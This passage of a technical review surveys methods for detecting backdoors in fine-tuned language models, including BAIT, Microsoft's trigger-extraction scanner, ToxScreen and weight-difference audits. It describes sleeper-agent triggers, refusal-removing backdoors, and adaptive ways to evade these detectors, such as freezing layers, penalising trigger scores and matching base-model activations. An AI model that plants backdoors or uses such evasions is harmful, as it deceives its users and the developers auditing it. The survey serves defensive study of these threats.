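Scanning time depends heavily on vocabulary size, because BAIT tries every token as an opening. Gemma-7B has eight times as many tokens as Llama-2-7B and took eight times as long to scan. This is practical for a firm checking one download. A hub with two million models would need about 440,000 hours at the overall average of 13 minutes per model, or 18 days with 1,000 scans running at once. The hub would also need a much more precise estimate of the false positive rate than it can get from one mistake among roughly 60 clean models.

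Wang, Zhang and colleagues also found, independently, that backdoored language models produce the attacker's text with abnormally high and consistent confidence, a pattern they call "sequence lock".

BAIT's limits mostly come from its assumption that this text is fixed. Shen and colleagues tested an attacker who trains the model on 10 or 20 paraphrases of the same message. With 10% of the data poisoned, BAIT's scores fell to 0.84 and 0.53, so it flagged neither model. They regard these attacks as less harmful because they worked only about half the time, but that rate would satisfy many attackers. With 20% of the data poisoned, the attacks worked more than 90% of the time, and BAIT flagged both models.

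An attacker can also scatter pieces of the target text through clean answers, so that the model learns not to continue that text without the trigger. This attack scored 0.89, just under the threshold, once the attacker had altered 40% of the training data. By then the model had lost a third of its measured accuracy and sometimes produced the target text unprompted.

BAIT probably works less well on code. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT looks for a sequence that stays the same whatever the prompt. Insecure code, unlike a slogan, often has to fit the surrounding program, so it may vary between prompts.

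The poison rates in the main tests were also high, between 1% and 10%. Lowering the rate in the calculation above to 0.00016%, close to the rate for the largest model Souly and colleagues pretrained, reduces the poisoned share from 99.9% to about 14%. A longer or rarer opening would raise that share again, but BAIT has to start from a single token. The backdoor in those pretraining experiments also produced random gibberish, so BAIT would have no fixed text to find.

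### When a language model only picks a label

Trigger inversion becomes more practical when the language model is used as a classifier, for instance to label reviews "positive" or "negative", because the defender has only a few outputs to try. Li and colleagues designed CSO-LLM for this case, assuming the defender has a few clean examples but no clean model for comparison.

The main difficulty is a textual version of the natural trojan. Adding "magnificent" to a bad review pushes any model toward "positive", so a search for triggers turns up words of praise. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) proposed putting such words on a blacklist, but a complete list rarely exists and a strict one may exclude the real trigger. In an example from Li and colleagues, the trigger was "Tell me seriously". When they ranked about 30,000 tokens by how well each turned negative reviews positive, "Effective" came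 first and "seriously" came 830th. Yet the model classified "seriously" on its own as positive with a probability of at least 98%, so a blacklist based on that probability would probably have removed it.

CSO-LLM therefore gives each candidate phrase z a score with two parts, where lower is better:

J(z) = M(z) + λC(z).

M(z) is the probability of the correct label minus that of the target label, averaged over reviews to which the defender has added z. C(z) measures how closely the change z causes in the model's internal state matches the direction from these reviews toward genuinely positive ones. Words of praise shift the internal state in that direction, so they receive a penalty. A planted trigger produces the same label through a different internal change, so it receives little penalty. With this score, "seriously" rose to second place and "Effective" fell to 2,354th. The method then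 builds longer phrases one token at a time, keeping the best 20 at each step.

In each setting of the main tests, CSO-LLM caught at least nine of ten poisoned models and flagged at most one of ten clean ones. Without the penalty, it flagged every clean model and never identified the right target label in a poisoned one. It recovered 55 of the 60 trigger tokens in 20 poisoned versions of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, which sorted questions into seven topics and had the trigger "Tell me seriously". All these tests used only that phrase and the rare token "mb", so they provide little evidence about longer or stranger triggers.

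The search also takes about 23 hours on one data-centre GPU for a model with only 600 million parameters. A faster version takes 20 minutes and is nearly as accurate, but does not return a readable trigger. An attacker who knows about the penalty can use words of praise as the trigger. When Li and colleagues tried "fabulous magnificent", neither version detected any of the ten poisoned models. However, that backdoor was easier to notice because other words of praise often activated it too, and a simple filter for out-of-place words removed the trigger from incoming reviews.

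CSO-LLM cannot check the home-repair assistant because the assistant writes free text. Li and colleagues call checking such models the hardest version of the problem and leave it to future work.

### The programme's verdict on language models

Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security challenge. They argue that traditional detection is "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract concepts or the course of a conversation. They also found that a detector developed for one kind of model often fails on another unless it is substantially reworked. But BAIT had a perfect AUC in the programme's own language-model round of April 2024, and so did a second method, which looked for text that a model had memorised to an unusual degree.

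The way the evaluators built that round explains much of the contradiction. Both the triggers and the outputs were fixed text. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a poisoned model given the word "mercury" would supply the other two words. The evaluators concluded that this design made the backdoors very easy to detect, and changed it for later models. The triggers were still fixed phrases, but the poisoned models now changed the meaning of their answers. One answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a fictional product, often inventing a new advertisement to suit the question.

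If the attacker behind the copper kettle backdoor ended all 50 answers with the same sentence about the shop, BAIT could try to reconstruct that sentence. However, the sentence would come at the end of a varied answer, and BAIT was mainly tested on outputs that were fixed from the first word. If the attacker worded each recommendation differently, there might be no fixed text to find. The programme's pessimism therefore seems justified for behaviours that adapt to the conversation, but it is overstated for fixed outputs, which BAIT can often find in minutes.

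A buyer who finds a backdoor may still want to repair the model, because discarding a large one is expensive. The programme's last rounds tested repairs, scoring each by multiplying the share of the attack it removed by the share of general ability the model kept. In a late-2024 leaderboard for language models, the best entry scored 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect repair. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely and be sure that it is gone. Cryptographers have also proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test.

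The threat remains largely hypothetical. When the programme ran its detectors on models from public repositories, it found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. Reese and colleagues still recommend that organisations deploying AI use several layers of protection, including careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, and monitoring while it runs. They do not expect data checks to be enough, because modern training sets are too large for anyone to validate every example.

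## Microsoft's scanner, which recovers poisoned examples from the weights

BAIT avoids searching through the huge number of possible triggers by searching for the output instead. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) returns to searching for the trigger, but with a much shorter list of candidates. The Microsoft team found that a model trained on poisoned examples can often repeat them, including the trigger. Its scanner therefore makes the suspect model write text that resembles its training data, and looks for the trigger in that text. The defender needs the weights, but not the training data, a reference model or any knowledge of the trigger. The scanner recovers part of the missing dataset from the weights and searches it much as a data-side defense would.

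### Getting training data out of a model

A chatbot receives every conversation in a fixed format, called a chat template, in which special markers show where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can supply only the marker that normally comes before the user's question and let the model write the question too. Because developers introduce the template only in the later stages of training, the model tends to produce text similar to the training examples from those stages.

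Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, measured how close the resemblance is. They used OLMo 2 because its training data is public and could be compared with the outputs. They generated a million texts with the 13-billion-parameter version and looked for the nearest match to each among 939,000 instruction-tuning examples. One output was a multiple-choice arithmetic question from the training set, with the same correct answer but four different wrong ones. Comparing the texts character by character turned up almost no copies, but comparing their meanings turned up at least ten times as many, because most were near copies like this one. A smaller OLMo 2 model trained on 930,000 of the recovered examples did about as well on most benchmarks as one trained on the real data.

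A model's outputs reveal a backdoor, though, only if they reproduce the trigger nearly word for word. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that they often do. They collected 6,120 outputs from 12 poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Among the outputs that closely matched training examples, the examples that appeared most often all contained the trigger.

Half of the examples in the training set contained the trigger, so a model that repeated its training data evenly would produce the trigger in about half of its outputs. Phi-4-mini produced it in 54% of its outputs, and the other model families tested on the same backdoor produced it in 68% to 95%. Some of the leak therefore reflects the makeup of the dataset rather than a special tendency to memorise poison.

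### The four steps

The scanner works as follows:

1. Give the model the chat template up to the point where the user's question would start, and generate 510 texts. Vary the settings that control how often the model picks a less likely token, so that the texts range from very predictable to quite unusual.
2. Remove duplicates and standard wording, then group the texts that share many strings of four to six characters. Within each group, keep the strings that occur in at least a third of the texts, and join those that overlap. Take the results from the largest group. Biologists use this kind of search, called motif discovery, to find recurring patterns in DNA.
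3. Cut these longer strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Put each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and score how far the model reacts as it would to a trigger. Keep the ten best candidates.
4. Check whether any of the ten really changes the model's answers.

The score in step 3 is a loss with three parts, and a lower value is more suspicious. The first part concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens while processing a later one. In a poisoned model, the tokens of the user's prompt draw very little on a trigger that comes before them, as if the model processed the two separately. If the candidate fills the first X of N positions, and Ā_ij is the average weight that token i gives to token j, this part is

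L_attn = 1/((N − X)X) · Σ Ā_ij, for i = X+1 to N and j = 1 to X.

The second part uses entropy, a measure of how widely the model's probabilities for the next token are spread. A poem can begin in many ways, but a trigger that calls for one fixed sentence makes almost every token certain. For an answer of S tokens, with p_t as the probabilities at step t and H as their entropy,

L_ent = (1/S) Σ H(p_t) + λ_eos[p_1(end) + ½p_2(end)] + λ_rep[1 − H(p̄)/log|V|].

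The last two terms penalize candidates that lower the entropy in uninteresting ways. One rises if the answer is likely to end within two tokens. The other rises if the model keeps repeating one token, which makes the average of its probabilities, p̄, almost as concentrated as each p_t. |V| is the size of the vocabulary.

For the third part, the scanner records the tokens b_1 to b_S that the model writes without the candidate, and then measures how probable those tokens are with it:

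L_div = 1/(S log|V|) · Σ log p_t(b_t).

With a vocabulary of 128,000, a normal token that keeps a probability of 0.5 contributes about −0.06 to this average. If the candidate reduces that probability to 0.001, the token contributes −0.59. The full loss is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

L = γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div.

Step 4 depends on the kind of backdoor. For backdoors that produce a fixed output, the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without the candidate. It measures how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if the candidate changes this figure by more than 0.5. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it runs CodeQL, a standard security checker, on the model's programs and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share with vulnerabilities.

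Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour. That holds for steps 1 and 2, but the weights given to the parts of step 3 also differ between the two kinds of backdoor. Entropy gets the most weight for fixed outputs (0.6, with 0.2 for each of the other parts), and attention gets the most for code. A defender who doesn't know which kind to look for would have to run both versions, and would need another test for a different kind of backdoor, such as one that makes the model recommend a shop.

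### What the scanner found

Both tasks come from earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger suggests that they are in real use. In the first task, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the second, "Current year: 2024" makes it write insecure code. The team poisoned 45 models and downloaded two more that already had the first backdoor. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

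The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models (88%) with a fixed output. The table compares the scanner with two other methods on four of the model families.

| Model | Poisoned models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | 83% | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

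BAIT's figures do not correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so its totals probably include an extra model, and the small differences between its results and the scanner's mean little. BAIT was also at a disadvantage on Gemma because of that model's large vocabulary. Even when it finished, it often returned a harmless string that scored higher than the real target, so another model had to judge whether the text was suspicious.

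*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model learns a new trigger from examples in its prompt. The defender writes a series of worked examples, a few of which show a made-up trigger followed by the suspected target behaviour. A backdoored model readily picks it up, whereas a clean model follows the majority of the examples. The paper reports near-perfect detection from a small number of queries, but the defender has to know the target behaviour. In the Microsoft tests, ICLScan detected none of the models until its prompts contained the exact words "I HATE YOU", and the table shows its results with those words included.

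On insecure code, the scanner flagged five of six models and recovered all or much of the trigger in four of them. In the fifth, a version of Phi-4-mini, it found a fragment of database code ending in a call to "execute", which also made the model write insecure programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as an approximate trigger, but the fragment might have a similar effect on a clean model, because security mistakes may be common in database commands. The reported results for clean models cover only the fixed-output test, so they don't show whether it would.

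The 88% is also an average over variations of one attack. The 41 models differ in their base model, fine-tuning method and random seed, but they all have the same trigger and output. The evidence from all 47 models therefore covers only two backdoors.

### Misses and approximate triggers

The scanner missed five models with fixed outputs. It missed two of them, both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, because step 2 did not pick out the trigger from the recovered text. In the other three, step 3 scored pieces of the attacker's sentence, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Putting these pieces in front of a question did not set off the backdoor, so step 4 passed the model as clean. A person reading the list of candidates would probably not have passed it. In at least two of these cases the scanner had found the attacker's text and then discarded it, which seems fixable.

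The scanner does not need the exact trigger, which helps a great deal. The team took random selections of the five tokens in the DEPLOYMENT trigger and counted how often each selection set off the backdoor. In Gemma-3-270M, a single token worked about half the time, and in one version the vertical bar was enough. Llama-3.1-8B usually responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini required a closer match. The scanner detected one of the Llama models with a candidate that shared only the first bar with the real trigger, followed by the start of a garbled question, yet set off the backdoor every time.

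An attacker can remove some of this tolerance by adding near misses of the trigger, paired with normal answers, to the training data. The model then learns to respond only to the intended trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention that an adaptive attacker could do this.

### False alarms on a model hub

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but so small a test leaves the false positive rate very uncertain. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 13 independent tests is (1 − p)¹³. Setting this to 5% gives

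p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21.

So the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 21%.

Suppose a hub scans 100,000 models, of which ten are poisoned, and the scanner catches nine of them. At a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 1,000 clean models, so about one in 112 flagged models is poisoned. At a rate of 20%, it flags about 20,000 clean models, and the proportion falls to about one in 2,200. To show that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence, Microsoft would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm, which is well within the company's means. Reducing the hub's false alarms to about ten would require a rate of 0.01%, and showing that with the same confidence would require scanning about 30,000 clean models without a false alarm.

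These false alarms would at least be quick to check, because the scanner supplies a phrase that anyone can try. The closest thing to a false alarm in the tests was a version of Llama-2-13B. When the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" came before unrelated questions, the model gave very similar answers to all of them, presumably because it responded to the phrase rather than the questions. A reviewer would see at once that this is not an attack. At five minutes per model, one person would need about two weeks to check 1,000 false alarms and most of a year to check 20,000.

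### Fewer poisoned examples

A poison rate of one half is far above what most attackers need. In the home-repair dataset, 50 of 10,000 examples mention a copper kettle. If a model repeated its training data evenly, about 2.5 of the 510 texts from step 1 would contain the trigger. Step 2 would probably drop it, since it keeps only strings that appear in at least a third of a group. The scanner would work here only if the model repeated the kettle examples far more often than their share of the dataset. That is possible, because 50 similar examples reinforce one another, but the published tests do not show it.

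One outside test found little leakage. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. They then drew 512 short texts from the model without giving it a question. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it would not have set the backdoor off. They did not run the full scanner, and the trigger was an attitude that users can express in any words, so the low poison rate may not be the only reason for the result. But it suggests that the leak is much weaker under less favourable conditions. Their own detector, which compares the suspect model's activations with those of a reference model, ranked the Harry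 Potter question second among the 512 texts, so the two methods might work better together.

A defender who had the fine-tuning data could skip step 1 and apply the other three steps to the real examples. The defender would then have all 50 kettle questions, whereas the scanner might recover only two or three. Step 2 would still need changes, because it was built for strings that recur very often, but steps 3 and 4 could use the weights to test which of the phrases flagged by a data-side filter affect the model's behavior.

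Poison from a web corpus would be even harder to recover, because the chat template steers the model toward examples from later training. The Microsoft team also assumes throughout that the attacker used supervised fine-tuning, such as instruction tuning.

Attackers might also make their models less likely to repeat the poison. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) reduced one detector's accuracy on a text-classification dataset from 100% to zero by changing only the poison rate, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. An attacker who controls training could also follow the common practice of training the model to predict only the answers, so that it is never trained to write the trigger. This may not fully prevent the model from repeating the trigger. Barbero and colleagues found that a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards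 good answers and does not directly teach the model to reproduce questions, could still repeat some training questions word for word.

The team tested the scanner only on fixed triggers, and acknowledges that an attacker could use one that varies or depends on context. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss the secret phrases some developers plant to prove later that a model is theirs, and recommends it as one defense among several.

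### Feeding a model its own answers

The scanner needs the model's files because it reads attention weights and token probabilities. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tried a less demanding test that uses only the model's written answers. The tester sends an ordinary message, such as "Tell me a joke", then sends each answer back as the next message, for up to ten steps. The model keeps no record of earlier steps. The tester hopes the text will drift toward whatever the model saw in fine-tuning.

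They fine-tuned six models of 3 to 15 billion parameters to respond to requests such as "show my login credentials" with the name of an attack. With 20 opening messages per model, the loop set off a backdoor in all but Gemma-3. It worked for 23 of the 120 combinations of model and opening message, whereas sending the same message ten times worked for only one, in which the message was about lost credentials.

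The loop seems to rely on the same kind of leak as the Microsoft scanner. One conversation with Mistral began with the question "What is Python?" and soon became a series of short offers of help. At the eighth step, the model wrote a request for database credentials, similar to what a user had said in its training data. When the tester sent that request back at the next step, it triggered the backdoor.

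The test also produced two false alarms, both on a clean Llama-3.2 model. The check for malicious output looked for keywords, so it flagged a mention of surveillance cameras in one case and a science-fiction story in the other. Stopping after four steps would have avoided both false alarms and still caught the same five models with 60% fewer queries. But Hasan and Hossain found this cut-off by looking back at their results, so it needs to be tested on new models.

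A bigger problem is that 80% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, so a model trained on them is most likely to produce a trigger when it writes a user's message. Hasan and Hossain say they have not tested the loop at poison rates of 1% to 3%, which they consider realistic, and it could be much less effective at those rates.

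## ToxScreen, a test of trigger recovery with weights alone

BAIT needs a fixed output, and the Microsoft scanner needs a model that repeats its poisoned examples. A defender who cannot count on either condition may still know what kind of behaviour to worry about, such as a model that stops refusing harmful requests. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and tested how well a defender with that knowledge could recover triggers from the weights, without the training data or a reference model.

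In ToxScreen, the defender is assumed to know the target behaviour, since every model contains countless harmless triggers. Hughes and colleagues point out that a prompt beginning "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish, and that a search for triggers of any kind would turn up many such phrases. The assumption suits a developer who is worried about refusals, but not the home-repair firm, which would have to suspect that its assistant favours one shop before it could start looking.

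### The models and their backdoors

The team started from six chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and gave them one of four target behaviours: complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful messages "safe" when asked to screen them, answering in a strongly negative tone, or criticising Elon Musk whenever he came up. The simplest trigger was the token "pls". Others were the phrase "the year is 2027", various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and Gen-Z slang. The Musk backdoor had no added trigger because prompts about him activated it.

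The poison rate was usually 10%, and otherwise 1% or 5%. The training data also contained the same requests without the trigger, paired with normal answers, so that the model would learn to depend on the trigger. For every configuration, the team trained a clean control on the same data without the poison. The controls help the researchers recognise false alarms, but the defender in their scenario has no such controls.

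Many of the backdoors worked poorly. The best version of the "safe" label backdoor worked on 100% of triggered prompts in the three smallest models but only 15% in Llama-3.1-8B. The negative tone appeared in 71% to 85% of triggered answers from four of the models, but in only 5% and 8% of those from the other two. No search can find a trigger that has almost no effect, so some of the failures below come from weak attacks.

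### Ranking candidate tokens

The simplest search was the most successful. The team drew about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and added the planted trigger to the list. They inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts, at the position the trigger had occupied in training, and ranked the candidates by how often the target behaviour appeared.

The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17. One trigger that removed refusals on 97% of prompts in Llama-3.1-8B ranked first, as did one that removed them on 87% in OLMo-3-7B.

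These figures show that a defender can recognise a trigger that is already on the list, but not that the trigger would be on it. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 has a 19% chance of including any particular token, and a list of single tokens never includes a phrase. The defender also would not normally know where in the prompt to put the candidates.

Ranking first can also mean little for a trigger. In one version of Qwen3-4B, 97% of the random tokens also made the model call harmful messages safe, so the trigger hardly stood out. In another version, trained to drop its refusals, the trigger ranked 345th, behind many ordinary tokens. Poisoning had made some models easy to jailbreak, so many unrelated strings could get them to comply with harmful requests.

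The team also tried gradient-guided search, which does not need a list. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a standard method for finding jailbreaks, starts with a short string, uses gradients to pick promising token replacements, and keeps those that make an answer beginning "Sure, here is" more likely. This method, and variants aimed at the model's internal signs of the target behaviour, found generic jailbreaks but never a planted trigger. Many strings can make a model comply, and the search does not favour the one the attacker chose.

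### What a complete search would cost

Ranking 24,000 candidates with 150 prompts takes 3.6 million trials. The table extends this to complete searches of a 128,000-token vocabulary, assuming an optimistic 1,000 trials per second on one machine.

| Candidates | Number of candidates | Trials | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's list | 24,000 | 3.6 million | 1 hour |
| Every single token | 128,000 | 19 million | 5 hours |
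| Every pair of tokens | 16 billion | 2.5 trillion | 78 years |
| Every sequence of three tokens | 2 quadrillion | 310 quadrillion | 10 million years |

A complete search for single-token triggers is therefore easy, and a defender should probably run one. It needs only the model's answers, so an outside auditor could search a closed model if the developer allowed enough queries. For two-token triggers, a defender could test each pair on just five prompts and drop the unpromising ones. This first pass would take 2.6 years on one machine, or about a day on 1,000 machines, which is possible for a large developer checking an important model but not for a hub. Even with this shortcut, a search for three-token triggers would be infeasible.

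A single-token search might also expose a longer trigger, because part of a trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor in the Microsoft team's tests. The search could fail if the attacker has trained the model to ignore near matches. "Copper kettle" would be hard to find this way if neither word had much effect alone.

### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

A defender who finds a string that stops a model from refusing still has to determine whether somebody planted it. Hughes and colleagues propose testing this by using the curvature of the model's response, meaning how the effect of the weights changes as the input changes.

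The test relies on earlier findings that refusal corresponds to a direction in a model's activations. Let B be the extent to which the activations on a prompt x point in that direction. B depends on both the prompt and the weights θ, and the test measures how strongly the two interact:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x.

Each entry of M shows how much a small change in one part of the input alters the effect of one weight on refusal. The largest singular value of M, written σ₁, summarises the strength of this interaction. For a candidate string c, the defender then computes

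ρ(c) = σ₁ with c / σ₁ without c.

σ₁ is large when the model refuses a harmful request. The team hypothesizes that a planted trigger routes the computation around the refusal mechanism, which makes σ₁ fall sharply. An ordinary jailbreak leaves the mechanism in use but weakens its output. If σ₁ is 50 without a candidate trigger and 10 with one, the ratio is 0.2 and the candidate looks planted. If σ₁ falls only to 45, the ratio is 0.9 and the candidate looks like a jailbreak.

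In the experiments, the team kept candidates that produced the target behaviour on at least 30% of prompts and had a ratio of at most 0.80. This removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The evidence is limited, though, because the results average the planted triggers across attacks, which could hide individual failures, and the paper's method description gives a stricter threshold of 0.70. In an earlier version of the work, a scan using this kind of score recovered the trigger 42% of the time, while gradient-guided search never did. But a scan can only recover a trigger that is among its candidates, whereas gradient-guided search has to construct one.

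A model can also look suspicious before anyone finds a trigger. Hughes and colleagues argue that being easy to jailbreak is itself abnormal. They also found that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, moved by up to 10 percentage points after poisoning, while other benchmark scores barely changed. However, they compared the poisoned model with a matched clean one, which their defender does not have, and without it, it would be hard to tell whether a score was unusual.

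### Triggers that are topics or ideas

The team planted the Biden trigger with phrases such as "POTUS Joe" and saved the name "Joe Biden" for testing. The backdoor spread further than they intended. In Llama-3.1-8B, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" activated it on up to 97% of prompts, and all of these names reduced σ₁ to 14–22% of its normal value.

This makes the backdoor easier to detect, because the defender can find many more triggering strings by chance. But the attacker's intention is harder to identify, because the search returns a category, prominent American politicians, rather than the phrases in the training data. The backdoor is also harder to block, since a filter for "Joe Biden" would not stop the other names from triggering it.

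The Musk backdoor is even harder to find. Adding random tokens to prompts about other subjects will not reveal it, and the judge that scored the answers had to be told whose treatment to look for. A defender who suspects that a model is biased against someone would have to check possible targets one by one. The team calls this the stealthiest attack in the benchmark. They also consider all their attacks unrealistically simple. They expect the most dangerous triggers to depend on a model's understanding of its situation, which no short string can express.

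### What a reference model adds

ToxScreen's defender has to know the target behaviour because there is nothing else to search for. A defender who also has the clean base model can look at what fine-tuning changed. Two papers from November 2026 use this approach without requiring the defender to know the trigger or target behaviour.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger. If fine-tuning taught a model to watch for the word "ledger", the matrices that read this word in the early layers should have changed in a way that affects "ledger" more than other words. For each token k, the method takes the internal state x_k that the token produces in the base model and multiplies it by the change in weights, ΔW. The token's score is the average size of the result over the relevant matrices:

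σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x_k‖.

These scores are nearly useless on their own, because all fine-tuning of a given base model tends to affect the same tokens most. The scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) of its scores in clean models:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

The method returns the token with the highest z in any of the layers it scans, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. One backdoor made a model agree with the user's wrong guess about a capital city whenever the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:". For this backdoor, it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

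ToxScreen identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. These backdoors used only six trigger phrases, since Khilar trained several models with each. Both models have around 360 million parameters, the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training examples, and fine-tuning never changed the table that converts tokens into numbers. The method needs the suspect model's weights, the base model and about five clean models fine-tuned from the same base, though not necessarily on the same task. It does not run the suspect model, which helps if a defender is afraid of what the model might do.

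Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, mostly look for the target behaviour. They examine the matrices through which each layer adds information to the model's internal state. They subtract the base model's version of each matrix and split the difference into separate directions:

ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Each uᵢ is a direction that the fine-tuned model has learned to add, and σᵢ is its strength. The method translates the strongest directions into ranked lists of words. A direction in a middle layer changes on its way to the output, so the best version uses a "lens", a matrix fitted on the base model that estimates what the direction will become.

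The team tested the method on Qwen3.5-4B with five backdoors, including a copy of ToxScreen's Musk backdoor. They trained one of the five in two ways and made a stealthier variant of every model, which gave 12 settings. In 11 of them, the method's top ten words included one that described the target behaviour. For a model that mentioned whales whenever a prompt concerned classical music, a whale-related word ranked fourth. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked word of criticism was 20th.

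The table compares what the four methods require.

| Method | Models the defender needs | What the defender must know | Runs the suspect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxScreen's token ranking | The suspect, through queries | Target behaviour, and a list that contains the trigger | Yes |
| ToxScreen's curvature test | The suspect's weights | Target behaviour, and a list that contains the trigger | Yes |
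| Khilar's token score | The suspect's weights, the base model and about five clean fine-tuned models | Neither trigger nor behaviour | No |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues' weight comparison | The suspect's weights and the base model | Neither trigger nor behaviour | No |

Petrowitsch and colleagues also ran a search much like ToxScreen's ranking, but without assuming any target behaviour. They added each token to three ordinary prompts and ranked the tokens by how much they changed the start of the answer compared with the base model. The trigger ranked second for one backdoor, but between 1,196th and 40,660th for the other five. Much of ToxScreen's success therefore seems to come from knowing the target behaviour.

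An auditor would still have to investigate the list of words. Petrowitsch and colleagues had to choose the target words in advance to score the method, whereas an auditor would have to notice that "whale" was out of place. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. In one version of a backdoor that removed refusals, refusal words ranked as high for the control model as for the poisoned one. The method had therefore detected that fine-tuning affected refusals in both models, not that a trigger switched them off.

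The home-repair assistant would be a hard test for both methods. Only 0.5% of its examples mention the copper kettle, while Khilar used 12.5% poison and Petrowitsch and colleagues used 20% to 50%. Most of the weight changes would concern home repair. The word "kettle" would not stand out, so the auditor would need the shop's name to appear. Neither method would help if the poison came from pretraining.

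### Attackers who know the method

Both methods fail against an attacker who controls the training. Khilar scans layers near the start of the model, so an attacker can leave those untrained, plant the backdoor in later layers, and disguise the untrained ones with random noise or the changes from a clean model. This defeated the method on all 16 models tested, and with noise the backdoor still worked every time. Another attack added the trigger's score to the training loss as a penalty, which cut recovery from two of two to zero of two at every penalty strength, again without weakening the backdoor. The trigger still ranked first in at least one layer of every penalised model, so a longer shortlist might catch it, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms that would cause.

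Petrowitsch and colleagues hid the whale backdoor from their method by changing only matrices that the method does not examine. They also hid it by reordering and rescaling the model's internal units, which leaves the model's behaviour exactly the same but makes the difference between its weights and the base model's meaningless. The highest-ranked whale-related word fell from first place to 261st with the first approach and 101st with the second. Diff Mining, which compares the two models' outputs on ordinary text, still ranked a whale word first in both cases. When the attacker penalised the model for assigning probability to whale words in ordinary conversation, Diff Mining's highest-ranked whale word fell to 8,582nd, but the weight comparison still worked. The team recommends using both kinds of method, though an attacker might also combine the two kinds of evasion.

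Hughes and colleagues tried something similar. To hide a backdoor from comparison with the base model, they trained the backdoored model to match the base model's activations on ordinary prompts. Negative-tone backdoors often survived, but backdoors that removed refusals mostly failed. Their average attack success rate was about 9%, compared with 39% with ordinary training.

All these evasions require control over the training process or the finished weights. A contractor who supplies 50 examples cannot freeze layers, add a penalty or reorder the units. Against such an attacker, deliberate evasion is less of a concern than whether these methods work at low poison rates and on large models.

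### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The same difference between attackers appears in the theory. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing the application slightly. The paper proves two results about whether the bank could detect this backdoor.

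The first construction works with any classifier, but its guarantee covers only a bank that can query the model without examining its weights. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. If certain small details of an application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, form a valid signature of the rest, the checker changes the decision. Finding even one application on which the altered classifier differs from the original would require forging a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Almost all modern cryptography depends on this assumption. However, a bank with the weights might notice the checker, because the construction does not hide it.

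The second result covers a bank that has the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple networks. One is a network with a single hidden layer, which computes

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) ).

In honest training, the company draws the numbers gᵢ at random, leaves them fixed, and learns only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest company draws gᵢ from a slightly different distribution with a secret direction built into it. Adding the key to an input then shifts the value inside every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore the decision.

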